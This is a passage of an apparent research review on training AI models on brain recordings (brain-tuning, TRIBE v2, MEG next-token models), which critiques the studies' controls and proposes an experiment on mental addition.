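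Researchers could test the central assumption now, without operating on anyone. The forum post suggests training a student network on a noisy, compressed version of an artificial teacher network's internal activity. The teacher's workings are fully known, so researchers could change an intermediate value in both networks, or give both an input unlike any in training, and check whether they still agree. They could then reveal less of the teacher's activity until the networks stop agreeing, and compare the share revealed at that point with the share of a human brain's activity that a scanner or implant captures.

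## Training on neural recordings and checking the result

Several groups have already trained networks on brain recordings. Some adjust an existing language or speech model until its internal activity predicts the recordings, a method called brain-tuning. Others train a network to predict how a brain will respond to a film or a story. A few train a network to continue a recording, which is close to what Max H imagined.

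When training on recordings improves a model, the cause may have little to do with brains. A network that has to meet a second target has less freedom to fit its training data too closely, and this can make it better on new data whatever the second target contains. Engineers call this regularisation, and sometimes add random noise to get it. The model may also benefit simply from training on more text or speech. To separate these explanations, researchers train control models on something other than the real recordings.

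| What the control model gets instead | What it would rule out if real recordings did better |
|---|---|
| Only the same text or audio | More exposure to the material explains the gain |
| Recordings shuffled so that they no longer match the material | Regularisation explains the gain |
| Another person's recordings of the same material | The gain comes only from what people's brains have in common |
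| The internal activity of another AI model | The same help was available without a brain |

### Brain-tuning a speech model

*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) uses two speech models, Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT. Each has 90 million weights and had learned from 960 hours of audio by filling in missing stretches of sound. The brain data came from eight people who listened to stories from the Moth Radio Hour, a podcast, inside an fMRI scanner. The researchers trained the models on data from the three people with the most recordings, about 16 hours each, and kept the other five for testing.

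Each training example pairs ten seconds of audio with a single scan, which allows for the delay in the blood response. An extra layer on top of the speech model turns its activity into a predicted response at some 30,000 places in the hearing and language regions. The loss is the squared error, averaged over a batch of N examples:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (recorded response − predicted response)²

Earlier work, such as *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (2025), produced a separate model for each participant. Moussa and Toneva instead used one model, with the same extra layer for everyone, to predict each person's response to the same clip in turn.

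To test the result, they fitted an encoding model that predicted each person's scans from the speech model's activity. The tuned models needed about a fifth as much data from a new person to match the original models' best score, and with all the data they scored up to 50 per cent higher. The tuned models also did better on a different dataset, in which 16 people heard a 56-minute story. The gains carried over to people whose scans were not used in training, so most of what the models gained must be something that people's responses share.

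More training on the same audio without scans didn't improve the match with brains, so extra exposure to the audio doesn't explain the gain from training on scans. In another control, the researchers replaced the scans with the internal activity of the text model Llama 2. This improved the match less than the scans did, and the improvement levelled off as the data grew. The scans therefore contained information useful for predicting brain activity that Llama 2's activity lacked.

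The results on language skills are less impressive. One test involves identifying which speech sounds occur in a clip and the other involves sorting sentences into three phonetic types, though Moussa and Toneva describe both as semantic. Brain-tuned models improved on both tests as the training data grew, and eventually matched the models tuned on Llama. If tuning on a text model helps as much, the speech models may have learned about language in general from the scans, rather than anything specifically human. The study also had no control with shuffled scans, so regularisation could explain part of the gain in skills, though it is less likely to explain the better predictions of new people's brains.

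### Making a model less like a brain

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did use shuffled scans, and approached the question from the other side by training models to resemble brains less. They used versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama with at most about a billion weights. Their data came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and from six people reading stories from the Moth Radio Hour. The loss has two parts:

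loss = 0.1 × L_text + 10 × L_brain

L_text is the usual loss for predicting text. L_brain is minus the squared correlation between the recorded scans and an extra layer's predictions of them, so it falls as the predictions improve. In normal training, the correction passes from the extra layer down into the model, and both change to lower the loss. Merlin and Toneva reversed the sign of the correction on its way into the model. The extra layer gets better at finding information about the scans in the model's activity, while the model changes to make that information harder to find. Squaring the correlation matters because a model that predicted the exact opposite of every scan would still contain all the information.

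The control model went through the same training, including the reversal, but with the scans in a shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva compared the two models only where they predicted text about equally well and the alignment with the brain had dropped. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, both conditions held for six of the eight participants.

They then tested both models on more than 200 sets of language problems. For each set, they trained a probe to find the answer, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, in the model's internal activity. Overall, the probes did better on the control model significantly more often. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama, just missed significance for GPT-2 on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and was inconsistent for GPT-2 on the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the alignment.

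Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is crucial for linguistic competence. Their control is a good one, and it shows that the match between text and scans matters. But a scan of someone reading depends partly on the grammar and meaning of the words. Training that removes whatever predicts the scan will therefore remove some information about both, and probes for that information will do worse. A model trained to hide whatever predicts a linguist's notes on the text would probably do worse too, but that wouldn't show that models need to resemble linguists. The win rates also count only how often one model significantly beats the other, not by how much, so it is hard to tell whether a user would notice the difference.

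Merlin and Toneva also trained models in the normal direction, to predict the scans better. These brain-tuned models beat the control in every setting, but that comparison is less clean because the control, unlike the brain-tuned models, had been through the reversed training. The brain-tuned models also beat the original models, which had no extra training, in most settings but not all. A cleaner comparison would use a model tuned in the normal direction on shuffled scans, but the study didn't include one.

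Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, ran that control on three Pythia models, using 627 sentences and scans of people reading them. The added loss rewarded the model for producing similar activity for sentences with similar scans. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities between sentences is identical in the model and the scans, but noise in the scans limits the achievable score to about 0.54. Training on the real scans raised the score from 0.095 to 0.337. Training on targets with no connection to the sentences, such as shuffled scans or random noise, still raised it to as much as 0.31, and matching the scans to the right sentences added only 0.03 to 0.07. The models did not get detectably better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

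Rahbar found that shuffled scans score about k/n against the real ones, where k is the number of dimensions in the scan data and n is the number of sentences. Here k/n is 128/627, or about 0.2. With so many dimensions and so few sentences, even unrelated arrangements look somewhat alike. Calculating this ratio before training a model would have given some warning of this.

This doesn't overturn the results of Moussa and Toneva or Merlin and Toneva, because both studies tested similarity on held-out material, while Rahbar measured it on the sentences used for training. But it does mean a rise in a similarity score is almost uninformative unless it is compared with the shuffled version.

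All of these experiments concern understanding language, which is only part of thinking. Karpov and colleagues studied something closer to deliberation in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024). They trained BERT and some related models on brain scans of people making moral judgements, on a benchmark of moral questions, or on both. The models' match with the scans didn't improve significantly, so the experiment couldn't show how a closer match would affect their moral reasoning.

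### Predicting the response to a film

A network can also learn to predict brain activity from what a person sees or hears. The largest example is TRIBE v2, built at Meta and described in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026). Existing AI models process the video, sound and words, and TRIBE v2 learns to predict fMRI responses from their internal activity. The researchers trained it on 452 hours of scans from 25 people and tested it on another 666 hours from 695 people.

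TRIBE v2 generalises well to new people. Without retraining, it predicted the average response of new groups to new films and stories. For 176 people watching film clips, its prediction had a correlation of close to 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical individual's scan. With up to an hour of data from a new person, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple linear model trained from scratch on the same person.

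A model can predict a group's average response better than most members' scans do partly because averaging over many people cancels most of the noise, while a single person's scan keeps all of it. A correlation of 0.2 means that only about 4 per cent of the variation in one person's scan follows the group. The rest is noise and whatever was particular to that person, possibly including most of their thoughts about the film. TRIBE v2's correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16 per cent of the variation in the average.

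The model, which Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls "a digital twin of human neural activity", also reproduced the results of some classic experiments. It predicted stronger responses to faces, places, bodies and written words in the brain regions known to respond to each, and more activity on the left side of the brain for sentences than for lists of words.

Whether the model deserves that name depends on how it gets its predictions. In an independent audit, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) tested it on some of the most basic facts about the senses and found large gaps. In people, the early visual areas form a map of the visual field, and the right half of the brain handles what appears on the left. Strawa gave the model videos of a checkerboard flickering on one side or the other, but its predictions for the two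 halves of the brain did not differ in this way.

TRIBE v2 also did poorly on hearing. Neighbouring patches of the human auditory cortex prefer different pitches, but the middle half of the preferred pitches in TRIBE v2's predictions spanned only 0.14 octaves. The method could have detected a pitch map, because it found a span of 2.0 octaves in a stand-in model that Strawa had deliberately given one. The predictions were right about motion. Of the 1 per cent of places they showed as most sensitive to movement, 22 per cent were in the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex.

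Strawa had predicted that the visual map would be missing, because TRIBE v2 averages its video features over the whole picture before using them. The missing pitch map is more surprising, since the audio part has no such step. In both cases, the model can predict later areas, such as those for faces and motion, without reproducing the maps in the areas that feed them. TRIBE v2 predicts every area from one shared set of internal numbers instead of passing information from area to area as a brain does, so there was little about the brain's mechanism to recover from it.

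TRIBE v2's predictions contain information about the stimulus. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) used its predicted responses as extra training data for programs that identify which image a person is looking at. This worked better than pairing the same predictions with the wrong images, on average in all eight people tested, so regularisation alone doesn't explain the benefit. But TRIBE v2 can only add information that comes from the image and from how people generally respond to it.

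This is a serious limit for anyone interested in thought. Two people can look at the same bar chart, one to find the highest bar and the other to check the labels for mistakes. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) compares TRIBE v2's predictions with scans of people looking at charts and finds that they agree mostly in brain regions involved in perception. How to tell the model what question a viewer has in mind is still an open problem. d'Ascoli and colleagues also acknowledge that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer.

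Researchers have come closer to the underlying mechanism in mice, where they can record individual neurons. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching videos. After being fitted to a small amount of data from a new mouse, the network could predict that mouse's responses, including responses to types of stimulus it had not been trained on, such as moving dots. What the network learned about each neuron's responses also helped predict that neuron's anatomical type and connections, which the researchers could check against a wiring diagram of the same tissue.

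That is a much stronger test than Meta's, because nobody trained the network to predict anatomy. Still, neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to be connected, so a model can provide clues about the wiring without using that wiring in its calculations. Recordings from mice watching videos also provide little evidence about reasoning.

### Continuing a recording

The closest real examples of Max H's thought experiment use MEG instead of fMRI. *GPT2MEG* (Csaky, van Es and colleagues, 2024) turned the recordings into tokens and trained a transformer on them like a language model, with labels for the person and the task. The model imitated the statistics of real recordings better than older types of network did. *MEG-GPT* (2025) describes a similar model trained on recordings of people at rest, which generated realistic activity and provided features that helped other programs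 decode recordings from new people.

Those models worked with short stretches of activity, less than a second in the case of MEG-GPT. *Scaling Next-Brain-Token Prediction for MEG* (Csaky, 2026) extended this to a minute and removed the labels, so the model has to infer the person and the task from the recording. The data cover 68 brain regions sampled 100 times a second, or 6,800 numbers per second. One network compresses these into 400 tokens per second and can rebuild the signal from them with a correlation of 0.944 with the original. A transformer with 336 million weights then trains on the tokens with the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It trained on 420 hours of recordings, or about 600 million tokens, while Llama 3's training text had up to 25,000 times as many.

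Csaky tested the model on recordings of people resting, reading or listening, taken from a third dataset that neither network had trained on. The model received the first 61 seconds of each recording and then ran open-loop for nearly four minutes, generating about 94,000 tokens.

To check whether the simulated activity still looked like brain activity, Csaky calculated summary statistics for each half-minute, such as how the signal's power was spread over slow and fast rhythms. The simulations drifted gradually but mostly stayed within the range of real recordings for the whole four minutes, which is a strong result for such a long open-loop run.

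Csaky also tested whether the simulation depended on its opening minute. Each real continuation was compared with two simulations, one started from its own opening and one from another session's opening during the same type of task. The simulation with the matching opening was closer, even at the end. On a measure of how activity in different regions rises and falls together, its distance from the real continuation was 0.088 to 0.130 smaller, depending on the task. The advantage shrank as the simulations got longer, and it was generally smaller when the model started from only half a minute.

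None of this shows that the simulated activity contains a recognisable thought. The tests are like judging simulated speech by its pitch, loudness and pauses, so nonsense in the right accent would pass. People have characteristic brain rhythms, and each session has its own quirks, such as how the person's head sat in the scanner. A model could beat the swapped openings by continuing these patterns.

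The model learns only from the recordings, so regularisation isn't the worry here. The model needs to be compared with something that clearly doesn't think. A simple program could measure the rhythms in the opening minute and how the regions vary together, then generate random noise with the same properties. Csaky left out simple baselines, arguing that standard ones fail to reproduce how channels vary together. A program built to match those properties would be harder to beat and might do quite well.

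Csaky also didn't test whether the simulated activity responds correctly to particular words or images. The model had no information about what people were reading or hearing, so it would be unfair to expect it to guess the next sentence of a story. A better test would use two recordings of the same person in the same session, thinking about different things. Suppose the recording stops just after the woman multiplying 17 by 24 has worked out 340. Researchers could train a decoder on her real recordings to recognise numbers she has in mind, then apply it to the simulation. If the decoder found 68 and then 408, the model would have continued her thought. Current decoders may not be good enough for this, and nobody has reported such a result.

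Csaky's roadmap, *Foundational Human Modeling*, treats brain recordings as extra information that is available during training but not afterwards. The longer-term plan is to mix brain tokens with words, images and actions, so that a model could deliberate in brain tokens before it answers. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) shows how this could go wrong. It gave a small Llama model fMRI data and trained it to produce the words a person was hearing, but the model mostly ignored the scans and predicted the words from the preceding text. The loss doesn't reward using a brain signal when the previous words are a better guide, so a model trained on mixed tokens may produce plausible brain activity that has no influence on its answers. *The Capacity of Thought* calls for controls in which the model runs without the real brain signal, and any work on mixed tokens will need them too.

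### A more convincing experiment

The available recordings are badly suited to the question. Csaky's roadmap lists roughly 27,000 hours of EEG in one clinical collection, but only about 20 hours of fMRI from people thinking aloud. Even if they spoke constantly at two and a half words a second, that would be just 180,000 words. It would probably be better to make new recordings of a simple task for which psychologists already know several methods people use. Mental addition is a good candidate, and the experiment could go like this:

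1. Record a hundred people with MEG for two hours each while they add two-digit numbers in their heads. This would give about half as many hours as Csaky trained on. In some blocks, ask people to start with the tens, in others with the units, and in the rest let them choose. Keep their answers, times and mistakes. Then check that a simple classifier can tell from the recordings which method a person was using. If it can't, use a better instrument before training anything.

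2. Make several copies of one base model and train them all on the same problems and answers, for the same number of steps. One copy also learns to predict the real recordings. The controls get no recordings, the same person's recordings of other problems of equal difficulty, another person's recordings of the same problem, or the internal activity of a larger language model. One more control should get artificial recordings predicted from the problem alone, as TRIBE v2 would predict them, with realistic noise added. These contain what the problem on the screen determines, so any advantage over them has to come from what the person did with it. Repeat everything with several random starting points.

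3. Test the copies on new people and on tasks for which no copy had recordings, such as subtraction and three-digit sums. Compare the pattern of mistakes as well as the number. The two methods of addition also differ halfway through. Someone who starts 47 + 38 with the tens will soon know that the answer is at least 70, while someone who starts with the units will know that it ends in 5. Interrupt people and ask what they have so far, then read an early answer from the middle layers of each copy.

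4. Change an intermediate step in both. In the models, find the activity that represents the carry and switch it off. In people, play a distracting number at the moment when they seem to be carrying. Write down beforehand which mistakes should follow. If people and models both carry as Column does, both should tend to give answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that need a carry.

If every copy improves by the same amount, the recordings added nothing. If another person's recordings work as well as the right person's, the model may have learned something that people share, which would still be worth knowing. The experiment would succeed if the copy trained on the real recordings made the predicted mistakes on new kinds of sum and the controls didn't. Even then, the finding would apply only to addition, and the work would have to be repeated for other kinds of thinking.
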